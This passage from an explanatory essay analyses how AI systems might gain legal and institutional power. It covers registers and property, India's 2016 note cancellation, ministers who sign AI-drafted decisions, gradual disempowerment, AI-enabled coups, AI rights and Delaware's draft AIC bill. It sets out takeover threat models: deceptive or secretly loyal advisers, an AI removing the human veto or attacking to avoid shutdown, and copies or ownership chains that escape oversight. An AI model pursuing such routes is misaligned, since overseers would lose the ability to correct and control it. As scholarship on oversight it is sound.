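| **Anna stays off** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both use the land, they fight and both get nothing. If each decides by tossing a coin, they fight a quarter of the time and each averages 1. If they instead follow the rule that whoever arrives first uses the land, and each arrives first half the time, each averages 1.5. Neither gains by breaking the rule, because a latecomer who uses the land anyway gets 0 instead of 1, and a first-comer who stays off gets 1 instead of 2.

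Hindriks and Guala call an institution a rule in equilibrium, meaning a rule that people can state and that each has reason to follow as long as the others do. On this view, "property" is a convenient name that joins two simpler rules, one about who arrived first and one about who may use the land. In *A Unified Social Ontology* (2014), a companion paper, Guala and Hindriks argue that all of Searle's "counts as" rules can be built this way. Binmore (2015), in *Institutions, rules and equilibria*, goes further and treats the equilibrium as fundamental. Searle's followers can object that a right is more than a pattern of people staying off someone's land, since a debtor owes the money even if every other debtor defaults. That is a fair objection to the theory of rights, but it does not help a creditor who cannot get anyone to collect the debt.

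On this account, a law does little if nobody acts on it. Hindriks and Guala mention a French law of 1799 against women wearing trousers that was still in place in 2010, long after anyone had tried to enforce it. They also describe American roads with a limit of 65 miles per hour where the police tolerate speeds up to about 75, so drivers treat 75 as the limit. An AI's title to a building, or a law against AI-run companies, could likewise have little effect if nobody enforced it.

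Suppose Anna is an AI-run company, and the rule gives the land to whoever is named in the register. The company is named there, but Ben moves in anyway. In the original game he gets 0, because Anna fights him for the land. Software can't physically fight him, so unless the company's employees or the police remove him, Ben gets 2 by ignoring the register, and the rule no longer protects the company.

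People can also replace the rule. Hindriks and Guala compare human property with the behaviour of a woodland butterfly, *Pararge aegeria*, whose males compete for patches of sunlight. The male that arrives first nearly always keeps the patch after a brief skirmish. Unlike the butterflies, people can invent a new rule and agree to follow it. They could decide that the register protects a company only if a human controls it.

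### The people who run the system

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a legal system needs most people to obey its rules, for whatever reason. It also needs officials to share standards for deciding what counts as law, and to criticise colleagues who depart from them. Hart called the most basic of these standards the rule of recognition. In Britain, it includes the rule that what the monarch and Parliament enact together is law. A society in which only officials accepted these standards might be "deplorably sheeplike", Hart wrote, but it would still have a legal system.

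Sceptics can take encouragement from this, because if the system depends on the shared practice of judges, registrars and police, all of them human, those officials could stop an AI without the whole population turning against it. A document also cannot confer power by itself. Flynn traces the American president's powers back to an election, then to the Constitution, then to the state conventions that ratified it. Those conventions' votes counted as ratification because of a clause in the Constitution itself. The reasoning is circular, and Flynn says that on Searle's theory the Constitution is valid because people accept that it is.

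But officials accept a set of rules, including rules whose results they may dislike. A registrar who receives a valid transfer of land to a company normally has no right to ask who will benefit from it. If the registrar refuses because the buyer seems sinister, a court can usually order the registration. These rules protect unpopular people from having their houses taken. The same rules would protect an AI-run company until someone with authority changed them.

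### India cancels its banknotes

India made such a change in 2016. On the evening of 8 November, the prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced on television that 500-rupee and 1,000-rupee notes, which made up about 86 per cent of the country's cash by value, would stop being legal tender at midnight. The notes were physically the same as before, but shops no longer had to accept them. People could still pay them into bank accounts until 30 December, and a few places, such as government hospitals, went on taking them for a short time.

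Within hours, a few people removed legal tender status from about 15.4 trillion rupees' worth of notes, without asking anyone who held them. No stockpile was large enough to protect its owner. An AI with a fortune in 1,000-rupee notes would have been no better protected than a person with small savings at home, and probably worse off, because the person could at least queue at a bank to exchange them.

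The episode also shows how much such a measure can damage the economy. The government had not printed enough new notes, and cash machines needed adjusting because the notes were a different size. The economists Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Gita Gopinath and colleagues estimated in *Cash and the Economy* (2020) that the shortage reduced output and employment by about two percentage points in that quarter, though the effect faded within a few months.

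The measure also largely failed in its main aim, which was to make undeclared wealth worthless. The Reserve Bank of India later reported that 99.3 per cent of the cancelled notes had come back. Nearly all the holders, honest or not, had turned the old notes into bank balances or new cash. An AI-run company with a few weeks' notice could likewise sell its land or transfer its money before officials cancelled its title, so the cancellation would no longer matter.

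### Why people keep accepting

The Indian government could coordinate everyone with one announcement. Even a shopkeeper who disagreed with the policy had reason to refuse old notes, because suppliers would refuse them too. No shopkeeper could have cancelled the notes alone the week before, because everyone else would still have accepted them. Individuals mostly accept money, titles and companies out of habit, and those who stop mainly inconvenience themselves.

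Banks that wanted to drop an AI-run company could face the same problem. Suppose two banks serve a company that both now consider harmful. Each gets a payoff of 3 while both serve it. If both drop it, the harm stops and each gets 4. A bank that drops it alone gets 1, because it loses the business and the harm continues.

Whether both banks leave then depends on what a bank gets if it stays after the other leaves. If it gets 3, each bank is willing to leave if the other does, and a credible agreement may be enough. If it gets 5 because it picks up its rival's share of the business, each bank does better by staying, whatever the other does. The banks would then need a regulator, which could make leaving the better choice in every case by imposing a fine of more than 2 for serving the company.

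Some people go along with a status only because they have no alternative. In *The Contract of Language*, Leezenberg (2011) gives the example of a worker who hears "You're fired!" and may leave without agreeing to anything. Such people cannot withdraw their acceptance, which weakens the sceptics' claim that humans can always stop honouring an AI's titles.

People may also lose by withdrawing a company's legal status. If the bakery's company lost its status overnight, the bakers would lose their employer and the landlord a tenant. A company with one shop would be easy to give up, but if a company ran the payroll for half a city, thousands of people would ask the government to wait, including many who had never wanted an AI in charge of it.

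Acceptance is probably more fragile for public office than for private property. Flynn points out that some institutions depend on beliefs about who deserves to hold power, such as the ancient Egyptians' belief that the pharaoh descended from the sun god, or the modern belief that governments derive their just powers from the consent of the governed. People who hold the modern belief might stop obeying a minister if they learned that a machine was making every decision, but few people have comparable beliefs about who may own a warehouse.

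### What each side has to show

Sceptics can rely on the argument about minds only if they find a step at which the law requires a human intention and will not attribute the machine's act to anyone else. The Chinese room argument may be persuasive about understanding, but it cannot show that the law contains such a step.

The sceptics have shown that an AI would depend on people to enforce its legal titles, but so does every other owner. They still have to show that those people would act together against an AI before it moved the assets.

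No individual can withdraw acceptance alone, but governments and central banks exist partly to coordinate such things, so opponents of this view have to explain why the authorities would fail. The authorities might depend too much on an AI-run company to act against it. They also might not know that an AI was running it. Indian shopkeepers could recognise a cancelled banknote by sight, but an AI-run company's entry in the register can look like any other.

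## The case that power passes through humans who keep signing

When an AI drafts a minister's decisions and the minister signs them, the AI isn't listed in any register, so officials have nothing to cancel. The signature is genuine, the minister holds office lawfully, and the police who enforce the decision are obeying a human being. The sceptics' arguments are much weaker here, because a person with a mind performed the act and everyone has the usual reasons to recognise it. The AI can exercise power this way without a company or a title, as long as an office-holder keeps approving what it prepares.

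The worry is older than AI, since most people in charge of anything large sign more than they can read.

### When the person in charge doesn't know

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate it, and they often rubber-stamp whatever their divisions propose. A country's president has real authority over only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

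The model has a principal, who has the right to decide, and a subordinate, who makes proposals. Suppose the principal is a housing minister choosing a site for a new town. Several sites look alike at first. Each would bring a benefit or loss to the minister and to the subordinate, and for each of them at least one site would be so bad that neither would choose blindly. The minister studies the sites and has probability E of learning everything about them; otherwise, the minister learns nothing. The subordinate does the same with probability e.

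If the minister is informed, she picks the option she prefers, whatever the subordinate thinks. If only the subordinate is informed, it proposes the option it prefers and she approves it. If neither is informed, nobody builds a town. The subordinate therefore decides with probability (1−E)e, where E is the probability that the minister is informed and e is the probability that the subordinate is.

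| | Minister decides: E | Subordinate decides: (1−E)e | No town: (1−E)(1−e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed minister, average department (E = 0.9, e = 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Overloaded minister, very capable AI (E = 0.1, e = 0.99) | 0.10 | 0.891 | 0.009 |

The minister has the same formal authority in both rows and could overrule any proposal, but the subordinate's share of the decisions rises from 5% to about 90%.

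The minister also chooses how hard to study the sites, and a better subordinate gives her less reason to. Suppose her favourite site is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite gives her a fraction α of B on average. Ignoring the time she spends, she can expect EB + (1−E)eαB, so the benefit of raising E is proportional to (1−αe)B. If α is 0.9, improving the subordinate from e = 0.5 to e = 0.99 cuts that figure from 0.55B to about 0.11B. Studying is then worth about a fifth as much to her, so a sensible minister with other work to do will read less.

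Overload and urgency also make people more likely to approve things they haven't checked. Aghion and Tirole mention outside examiners who first look at a thesis when it arrives and usually have to accept it because they have no time to do anything else. Sharing the job among several principals may not help, because each can leave the checking to the others. An AI that sends a board forty well-argued proposals in one morning would overload its members, leave them little time, and let each rely on the others to check.

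The model assumes that the two sides' interests overlap. The subordinate's favourite is always worth something to the principal (α is above zero), so approving it beats doing nothing. If B is 100, the minister can expect about 81 with the capable AI in the table when α is 0.8, and about 28 when α is 0.2. She could expect only 10 with no adviser. She is right to sign in either case, so losing control can leave a signatory better off.

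The model also assumes that the principal knows how far the interests overlap, but a minister with a deceptive adviser would not know this and would go on signing as if α were high. The model explains why she would stop checking, but it gives no reason to think the AI's aims are bad.

### What changes when the subordinate is an AI

Ministers have always signed papers that civil servants wrote, and few people call that a seizure of power. But a civil service consists of thousands of people who disagree with each other, talk to journalists and have to live under the policies they draft, whereas a single AI system could do the drafting in every department.

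Trust can also grow during use. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes how a system that can only talk gains influence over events as its user stops second-guessing it, and how the system's own answers affect how quickly this happens. A safety test before launch may show that no single answer could do much harm, but that can change after months of good advice.

*Looking back from 2041*, a work of fiction that its author says is not a prediction, imagines a future in which all but two small countries still require company directors to be human, and several also require human officers. The people in those posts increasingly let AI systems do much or all of their work. Only a tiny fraction of companies have no human control even in theory. In that world, Bayern's memberless LLC would be rare, and most AI-run companies would have an ordinary board.

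### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the problem from one signatory to whole societies. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to run them. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it has to keep enough of them willing to work. If AI systems did that work, the state would have less reason to respond to what people wanted.

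Power could shift to AI this way without anyone planning it. A firm whose managers review every decision will be slower than a rival that lets an AI decide, and will lose business to it. A government that insists on human administrators may fall behind its neighbours and lose influence to them. Elections and parliaments could continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and "what the law even is".

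Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while losing influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Rubber-stamping leads most directly to the relative kind, and the loss of influence might be hard to notice because public services could improve at the same time.

The best historical evidence for this case comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Their governments tend to be less responsive, which supports the claim that governments respond less to people they don't need. It doesn't show that humans would lose control altogether, because the rulers of rentier states are human and have prospered. Norway has also remained a democracy despite its large oil revenue, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived.

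Kulveit and colleagues argue that fixing one institution can overload another, which makes it harder to rely on governments to restrain companies and on voters to restrain governments. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would no longer depend on employers, but they would depend on the state much more than it depended on them.

### Leaders who no longer need officials

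In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry that a few people at the top of a government, an army or an AI company could use AI to seize power. Today even a dictator relies on other people to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. A leader who could replace these people with loyal AI systems would no longer need their agreement.

One of their examples of refusal is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused, but the third official in line signed the dismissal. The refusals still showed the whole country that the order was improper, and Nixon resigned within ten months. If software had prepared and issued the dismissal, no official would have had to resign to avoid carrying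 it out.

Much of *AI-Enabled Coups* concerns military robots and hacking, but one of its scenarios is almost entirely administrative. A popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they prioritize presidential directives, with only minimal checks that the directives are legal. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts allow it. The president's formal powers stay the same, but far fewer people are in a position to block an order.

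Davidson and colleagues also describe secret loyalties. An AI system could appear to serve a ministry while working for the head of the company that built it, and it could pass that loyalty on to systems it helped design. The minister would then be signing on behalf of the company head, whom she had never agreed to obey.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a leader who replaces ten thousand officials with AI removes their real authority. The leader doesn't automatically gain it, because one person cannot know what ten thousand people knew. The leader's power then depends almost entirely on whether the AI is really loyal. Davidson and colleagues accept that a coup using deceptive AI might succeed only until the AI systems took power for themselves.

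### Three roles for AI in the law

In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) looks at what happens when AI systems work on both sides of a legal rule. Kolt describes three roles for them and illustrates two with a start-up whose human founder has AI agents do the market research, design a prototype and write the pitch to investors.

The agents are subjects of law in practice, because they can do things that would be wrongs if a person did them, such as copying protected designs or inflating a sales forecast. They are consumers of law when they use contracts to buy data or license a patent, or when they sue over a broken deal, though they would need a human's help to sue because they lack legal standing.

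AI systems can also produce and enforce law, and this role bears most directly on signatures. Kolt mentions the case of Porto Alegre, Brazil, where the city council passed an ordinance about stolen water meters in 2023 that ChatGPT had written. The councillor who proposed it told his colleagues about ChatGPT's role only after the vote. But he had chosen the subject, and the others could read a short text about a familiar problem, so the council probably kept real authority over that decision. Legislators would find it harder to keep that authority over a thousand-page tax code written by AI.

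An AI that helps write the law may also help write the rules that apply to AI. Kolt's hypothetical example is a system that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations, which make it easier for AI agents to trade online. An AI could likewise draft a lenient rule about which decisions need a human signature. Kolt's milder, real example is Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, which guides their behaviour and credits several Claude models as contributors. Anthropic's staff invited the models to contribute, and in many cases they supplied the first draft.

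People constantly break minor rules, and officials don't have time to pursue most violations. AI systems could detect and punish nearly every one, which would leave little room for civil disobedience. Clerks and constables would also lose the discretion to overlook a rule they think is silly in a particular case.

Kolt still expects legal concepts to be useful for governing AI. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts this, arguing that autonomous AI exercises a kind of power that the categories "legal" and "illegal" cannot capture. The argument is least convincing where a human signs. When a minister signs an order, a court knows whose decision it is and can strike the order down. But the court may not discover that the minister never understood the alternatives.

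### Who gains from the signature

Suppose a minister approves a large data centre because an AI recommended it. The signed order looks the same whoever benefits.

In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, nobody in particular ends up in control. The supplier sells a useful product, the department saves money and the minister finishes work earlier, but none of them is directing the result. In a case of secret loyalty, by contrast, the head of an AI company may have wanted the data centre and arranged the recommendation. Kolt allows for this kind of human control, by companies or authoritarian governments, and also for the possibility that humans lose control of the agents.

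The AI could also have aims of its own. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI could leave humans with authority in form only, even without competition between firms or states. A human who can overrule an AI is an obstacle to it, whatever its goal is. Even an AI with a duty to protect people's welfare might lose little by taking away their veto. The paper compares the result to Alexis de Tocqueville's description of a mild, watchful government that keeps its citizens in permanent childhood.

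Only this last case clearly involves an AI gaining power for itself. With a secret loyalty, a person uses the AI to gain power. Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify, because AI systems would control what people and money do without having tried to. They would still have real authority, as a department does when its minister signs everything, even if nobody there is seeking power.

The remedies differ too. An audit that finds an AI's hidden loyalty could stop a chief executive's plot, but it would do nothing about a hundred departments that each had good reasons to stop reading what they sign.

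### Asking a second AI

A minister who doubts one AI adviser can ask another. Suppose each AI misses one harmful clause in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same clause only one time in a hundred. This would let an overloaded minister check far more than she could alone, and an adviser with its own aims would risk being exposed by a rival.

But the mistakes may not be independent. Kolt expects developers to build most legal AI agents on a handful of underlying models, so systems that look different may share the same values and blind spots. If both advisers make exactly the same mistakes, the harmful clause still gets through once in ten drafts despite the second opinion.

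Davidson and colleagues agree that rival groups could keep each other in check if all of them had access to powerful AI. They recommend that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. They fear that access will become more concentrated as costs rise and companies keep their strongest systems to themselves. When they wrote, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever had the top score on a well-known test of difficult science questions. Their notes also include some contrary evidence from a dataset in which the most expensive models from 2000 to 2020 came from four groups, while those since 2020 came from more than twenty.

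Competition is therefore a reasonable defence against one dishonest adviser, provided the advisers really are different. It offers much less protection against gradual disempowerment, in which competition is the main reason people hand over decisions. A minister with two excellent, honest advisers who agree has even less reason to study the sites than a minister with one.

### Refusing to sign

The most natural objection is that people can still say no. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes this objection at the level of society, arguing that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also organise, form hostile movements and change course, and Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major conflict before it arrives.

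This is a strong objection to the claim that disempowerment would be irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate resistance and reply that AI companies could use their wealth to influence politics and opinion, while governments could use AI to predict and suppress unrest. But suppressing unrest takes force as well as paperwork. If the police are still human and sympathise with the protesters, this part of the reply fails.

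Jedlička's objection helps an individual minister less. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, yet find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Aghion and Tirole's model gives the same result. An uninformed minister gets nothing if she refuses a proposal and something if she approves it, so she approves. A law requiring her signature on every decision would not change this, because she already has the right to refuse.

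The result would change if she had an alternative. Suppose the ministry keeps a small team of planners who can find a site worth 60 to her without the AI's help. If α is 0.2 and B is 100, the AI's proposal is worth only 20 on average, so she can turn it down.

She can also make her approval conditional. Aghion and Tirole note that if some proposals would harm the principal, even an uninformed principal can withhold approval until the subordinate provides evidence that rules out the harmful ones. She has to be able to verify that evidence, as with a flood map that a surveyor can compare with the ground. The AI's assurance that the site is dry would not be enough.

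*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends much the same precautions: independent fallback systems, people who still have the necessary expertise, and practice in switching from one system to the other. All of these cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. The planners need real sites to work on to keep their skills, and the ministry will have to justify their pay to the treasury every year.

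## The case for giving AI-run companies a legal form

Nobody can sue or fine an AI whose decisions take effect only through a minister's signature, so some lawyers conclude that AI systems have too little legal status. If an AI had to act through a company with a name, a bank balance and a registered owner, it would gain some formal legal power, but courts and regulators could then take action against the company.

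### Trading with an AI that has other goals

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make the most ambitious version of this argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider a future AI that is roughly as capable as people and wants things that people don't. People might switch it off or retrain it, and it might try to permanently prevent them from doing so. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by acting against the other, although both would be better off if neither did.

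The numbers below are only illustrative, and each cell lists the humans' payoff first.

| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI holds back, people get 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, people get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is better for people in both cases, and the AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

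A treaty would not help, because no court could enforce it against the winner. Salib and Goldstein also expect little effect from giving AIs a right against needless harm, like the one that protects some animals. They would instead give AIs the private-law rights that companies already have to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs. Courts can enforce an ordinary contract because the stakes are small, and each deal leaves both sides a little better off. After enough deals, both sides have a lot to lose from a war.

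Suppose trade will eventually bring each side another 10, but only if neither attacks. Each side then gets 13 if both hold back, compared with 5 for a surprise attack. Any trade worth more than 2 makes holding back the better response when the other side holds back. But attacking is still the better response to an attack, because it yields 1 rather than 0, so each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If trade is worth 10, each side should hold back unless it thinks the other is more than about 89 per cent likely to attack. If trade is worth 3, the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

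Contracts therefore make peace possible but don't guarantee it, and the result depends heavily on the payoffs. If an AI could win with few losses and keep the power stations and data centres for itself, victory might be worth far more than 5. Peace would also require people to still have something worth buying.

The argument works only if the AI's legal powers are real. If people could cancel its contracts and empty its account whenever they liked, it would have nothing to lose by attacking.

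### Finding out which AI did it

Nobody can sue an AI without knowing which one to sue. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with a story set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's AI and send out a cluster of cheap AI agents to examine the router and nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents visit him because something in his house has been using a defence contractor's network. The AI agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the AI that approved the connection.

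Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification links each AI action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identification tells the AIs apart as actors with their own goals, so that a penalty falls on the one that misbehaved. They think the law needs both, because an AI working for months with little supervision will make many decisions its owner never sees.

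The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. The owner gives a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to AIs below it. A contract or a transfer of the company's assets counts only if it carries the certificate. Anyone who receives such a contract can trace it to the company, and the company to its owners.

Thick identity is supposed to emerge by itself. Every AI needs money and computing power, whatever its goals, and A-corps would hold both. An A-corp's manager would be careful about sharing access, since an agent with different goals might spend the money on those instead. Companies that gave access to the wrong agents would run out of resources, and the survivors would be groups of AIs with compatible goals. These groups would try to avoid causing harm because paying damages would leave them less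 to spend on their goals.

The certificate works best for deals, because a seller who wants to be paid has a reason to ask for it. But in the story of the home network, the AI got in with default passwords, and no router would have checked for a certificate. Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption would not be enough, and they discuss legal mandates. A rule for firms that rent out computing power might be the most effective, since an AI cannot run without computing power.

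Copying an AI also weakens the incentive to behave. A court can take an A-corp's assets, but the AI that managed it could already be running another A-corp with the same goals. Competition would favour whatever kept a company solvent, and moving money out before a judgment can work as well as taking care. The proposal would make such transfers easier to trace by requiring a certificate for each one, but someone would still have to trace them in time.

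The owners of an A-corp would have formal authority over the company, but its AI manager would have much of the real authority. Whether this arrangement makes the AI governable depends on what the owners can do when they disagree with it.

### Delaware's offer

More than two million companies have their legal home in Delaware, so a new kind of company there could spread quickly. In July 2026, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, proposed one. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an artificial intelligence company, or AIC, in which an AI agent manages daily affairs. The state would test AICs in a regulatory sandbox, where selected firms operate under supervision and are exempt from some rules.

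Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez mainly argue that banning AI-run companies would fail. If the United States doesn't offer such companies a legal form that holds them accountable, they expect the activity to move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. Nay also co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science* arguing that nothing in several states' laws clearly stops an AI from operating a company with no human in charge.

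The worry about offshore companies is reasonable, and Hoel and Aguirre's scenario also starts with offshore registration. But the people most likely to hide offshore are the least likely to apply to a committee that includes the state's attorney general. A sandbox will mostly attract firms willing to be watched, so its results could look better than those of a law open to everyone.

Both authors also have an interest in the plan. Norm Ai leads the partnership developing it, and Delaware would collect the fees. According to Spotlight Delaware (2026), taxes and fees on companies already bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez called a new type of entity "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" when the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that some state should let anyone form a company from an AI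 agent and a digital currency.

Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the idea, gave a better reason for acting soon. He said that the bank Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to stock trading platforms, and that nobody is clearly accountable when such agents go wrong.

### Where a human must appear

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026. Its two main parts are a temporary chapter that sets up the sandbox and a chapter of company law for AICs. Each AIC has exactly one owner, called the member, and a manager that must be an AI agent.

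| Task | Who does it | Must it be a human? | Chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit a company to the sandbox | A committee with ten voting members | Yes | Sandbox |
| Answer the committee's questions | A named point of contact | Yes | Sandbox |
| Own the AIC | One member | No, and in the sandbox it cannot be | Both |
| Act for the member | A "member representative" | Yes | Company law |
| Sign official filings | The member, or an agent for it | The draft doesn't require it | Company law |
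| Run the business | The manager | No, it must be an AI agent | Company law |
| Sue in the AIC's name | The member | Only if its representative handles it | Company law |
| Receive lawsuits and notices | A registered agent with a staffed Delaware office | Yes | Company law |
| Switch the AI off | The member, which must swear that it can | The draft doesn't require it | Sandbox |

Suppose the bakery's founder wants an AI to run it as an AIC. She forms an ordinary Delaware LLC to be the member and names herself as its point of contact and representative. She applies to the committee, describing the risks and how the test will end. The LLC puts in enough cash, and the AI takes over. It can choose the shop, sign the lease and set the prices, as long as it records each action.

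In the sandbox, an AIC may test its product only with "counterparties", which the draft defines as entities, a term that excludes individuals. Taken literally, this means the AI-run bakery could supply bread to a hotel but could not sell a loaf to a walk-in customer. Before dealing with the hotel, the bakery would have to disclose that the state does not endorse it, when the test will end and where to complain. Its name would also have to include "AIC" or the full phrase. These requirements partly answer the sceptics' objection that officials cannot act against a company they don't know is AI-run, at least for companies that register honestly.

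The draft also closes the gap that Bayern found in ordinary LLC statutes. An AIC with no member dissolves, and its operating agreement cannot change that rule, so the founder could not withdraw and leave the program in control of the company.

The draft bill allows only the company's member to start a case to enforce the company's rights, although its principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the agents could file lawsuits as well as defend them. Using the courts against regulators is a large part of the danger in Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, and this restriction would make it harder for an AI to do that.

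The secretary of state or a delegate could suspend the bakery's test immediately and order the company dissolved, given reasonable grounds to believe that the owner had broken the rules or was acting against the state's interests. Each test must finish within 24 months, and the sandbox lasts 30 months. The act expires 36 months after enactment unless legislators extend it.

These powers make an AIC easier to control, but they also make it a poor basis for the peace that Salib and Goldstein have in mind. The member can dissolve the company at any time and take whatever remains after its debts are paid. An AI with goals of its own would have little reason to value property that the member could take away so easily. If legislators made the AI's property secure enough to give the AI a stake in peace, they would weaken the control that makes the Delaware plan look safe.

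### Owners behind owners

Requiring a member does not guarantee a human owner close to the business. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the member can be a person or an entity, and the company-law chapter allows both. But only entities can apply to the sandbox, and the successful applicant must become the member. Another company or similar body would therefore own every AIC while the sandbox lasts.

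That owner could be an LLC of the kind Bayern describes, whose operating agreement requires it to follow a program. Software would then make the owner's decisions, while the AI ran the AIC. There would still have to be a human representative, but the draft doesn't require that person to supervise the AI or understand the business. The representative's main obligation is to be available when someone sues. One person could probably serve as both representative and point of contact, since the draft doesn't forbid it.

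Signing is another weak point. The member must sign the certificate that creates the company, but an agent may sign for it if the filing states that the agent has authority. The draft doesn't limit this to human agents, and elsewhere it calls the AI manager "an agent of the AIC". Government Technology reported that Patibanda-Sanchez had earlier said agentic AI probably couldn't start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the process. If a court accepted software as the signing agent, that would remove one of those touches. Signatories affirm their filings under penalty of perjury, but that threat means little to a program.

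The draft also forbids an AIC from being the member of another AIC, presumably to prevent chains of companies with AI at every level. But it has no rule about indirect ownership. An AIC could own an ordinary LLC, if that fitted its stated purpose, and the LLC could become the member of a second AIC. The draft doesn't require the application form to include a question about who owns the applicant, although the committee could add one.

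The same AI could manage every company in the chain, because nothing in the draft stops copies of one agent from running many AICs. Cost would be a small obstacle. A thousand companies would cost $1 million a year in tax, at $1,000 each, plus the capital for each one. In the sandbox, the committee would be the main protection, since each new product needs a separate application and officials should notice hundreds of applications from the same address.

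That protection is temporary. Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants to be able to move the AIC law out of the sandbox if the tests go well. The sandbox chapter contains the committee's approval, the warnings to counterparties, the sworn ability to switch off the AI and the secretary of state's power to order dissolution. If legislators kept only the company-law chapter, thousands of AICs could register without anyone judging whether they should, though each would still need capital, a member and a named representative, and a court could still dissolve it.

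The committee could also relax other laws for companies in the sandbox. Applicants would list the rules they want waived, and the agency responsible for each rule could refuse. Callahan could not predict what companies would ask for. Criminal and consumer-protection laws would still apply, but the draft doesn't explicitly protect every restriction on AI. For example, a Delaware law in effect since April 2026 bars nonhuman entities from holding licences as doctors or nurses, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An applicant could ask for an exemption from that law, though the regulator would probably refuse.

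### Who pays for the damage

Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that firms would join the sandbox for its liability shield. An ordinary LLC protects its owner from the company's debts, but an owner who sets an agent to work can still be liable for harm the agent does. The draft removes that liability if the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time. The owner remains liable for using the company to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, and for allowing business they knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose.

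The Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker considers the liability shield excessively generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). How generous it is depends on two provisions that are hard to reconcile. One protects the member from the company's debts. The other requires the member to add money as needed to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, meaning that its assets must exceed its debts plus a minimum set by the secretary of state. Creditors can enforce this duty themselves.

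Suppose the minimum is $100,000 and the AI-run bakery has assets of $300,000. The AI orders contaminated flour, a hotel's guests fall ill and a court awards them $2 million in damages. The bakery would need assets of more than $2.1 million to be adequately capitalised, so it is over $1.8 million short. If the member has to supply that money, limited liability hardly protects it. Otherwise, the victims share $300,000 of the $2 million they were awarded.

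A judge would have to choose between these readings, but even the stricter one might not help the victims. The member is the founder's LLC, which may own nothing except the bakery. The LLC's limited liability normally protects her house and savings. An applicant has to prove it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but it could spend or distribute money later.

Argentina's bill relies more on human liability. It still requires a human legal representative and a human promoter (the person who sets up the company), and it gives the promoter unlimited liability. People would therefore answer for Milei's "non-human corporations", even though a machine made the business decisions.

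The difference could change which risks are worth taking. Suppose an AI-run company with $500,000 in assets could earn $200,000 from a shortcut that has a one-in-ten chance of causing $5 million in damage. The expected harm is $500,000, more than the gain, so the company shouldn't take the shortcut. With an effective liability shield, however, the owner can lose only the company's assets, an expected loss of $50,000, so the shortcut looks profitable. A promoter with unlimited liability and $5 million of her own would face the full $500,000 in expected damages and have good reason to forbid it.

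But a promoter with unlimited liability can lose only what they own. If the promoter owns $800,000 outside the company, the expected loss is $130,000 and the shortcut is still profitable. It stops being worthwhile only when the promoter and the company have combined assets of more than $2 million. Wealthy people might refuse to become promoters, while a fraudster could pay someone with no money to take the position. The promoter also has to be able to restrain the AI, because liability for a decision does little good if nobody could have changed it.

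Another objection is that a legal form can dilute responsibility even when it leaves someone to sue. Arbel and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who argues that the key question for law is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when AI causes benefits or injuries. On that view, an AIC adds a party that cannot feel shame or go to prison, and gives the humans around it someone else to blame. Arbel and colleagues reply that penalizing humans is not enough when an AI pursues goals its owners can't fully control. If both points are right, lawmakers should make the company liable while also keeping the people who chose to deploy the AI liable.

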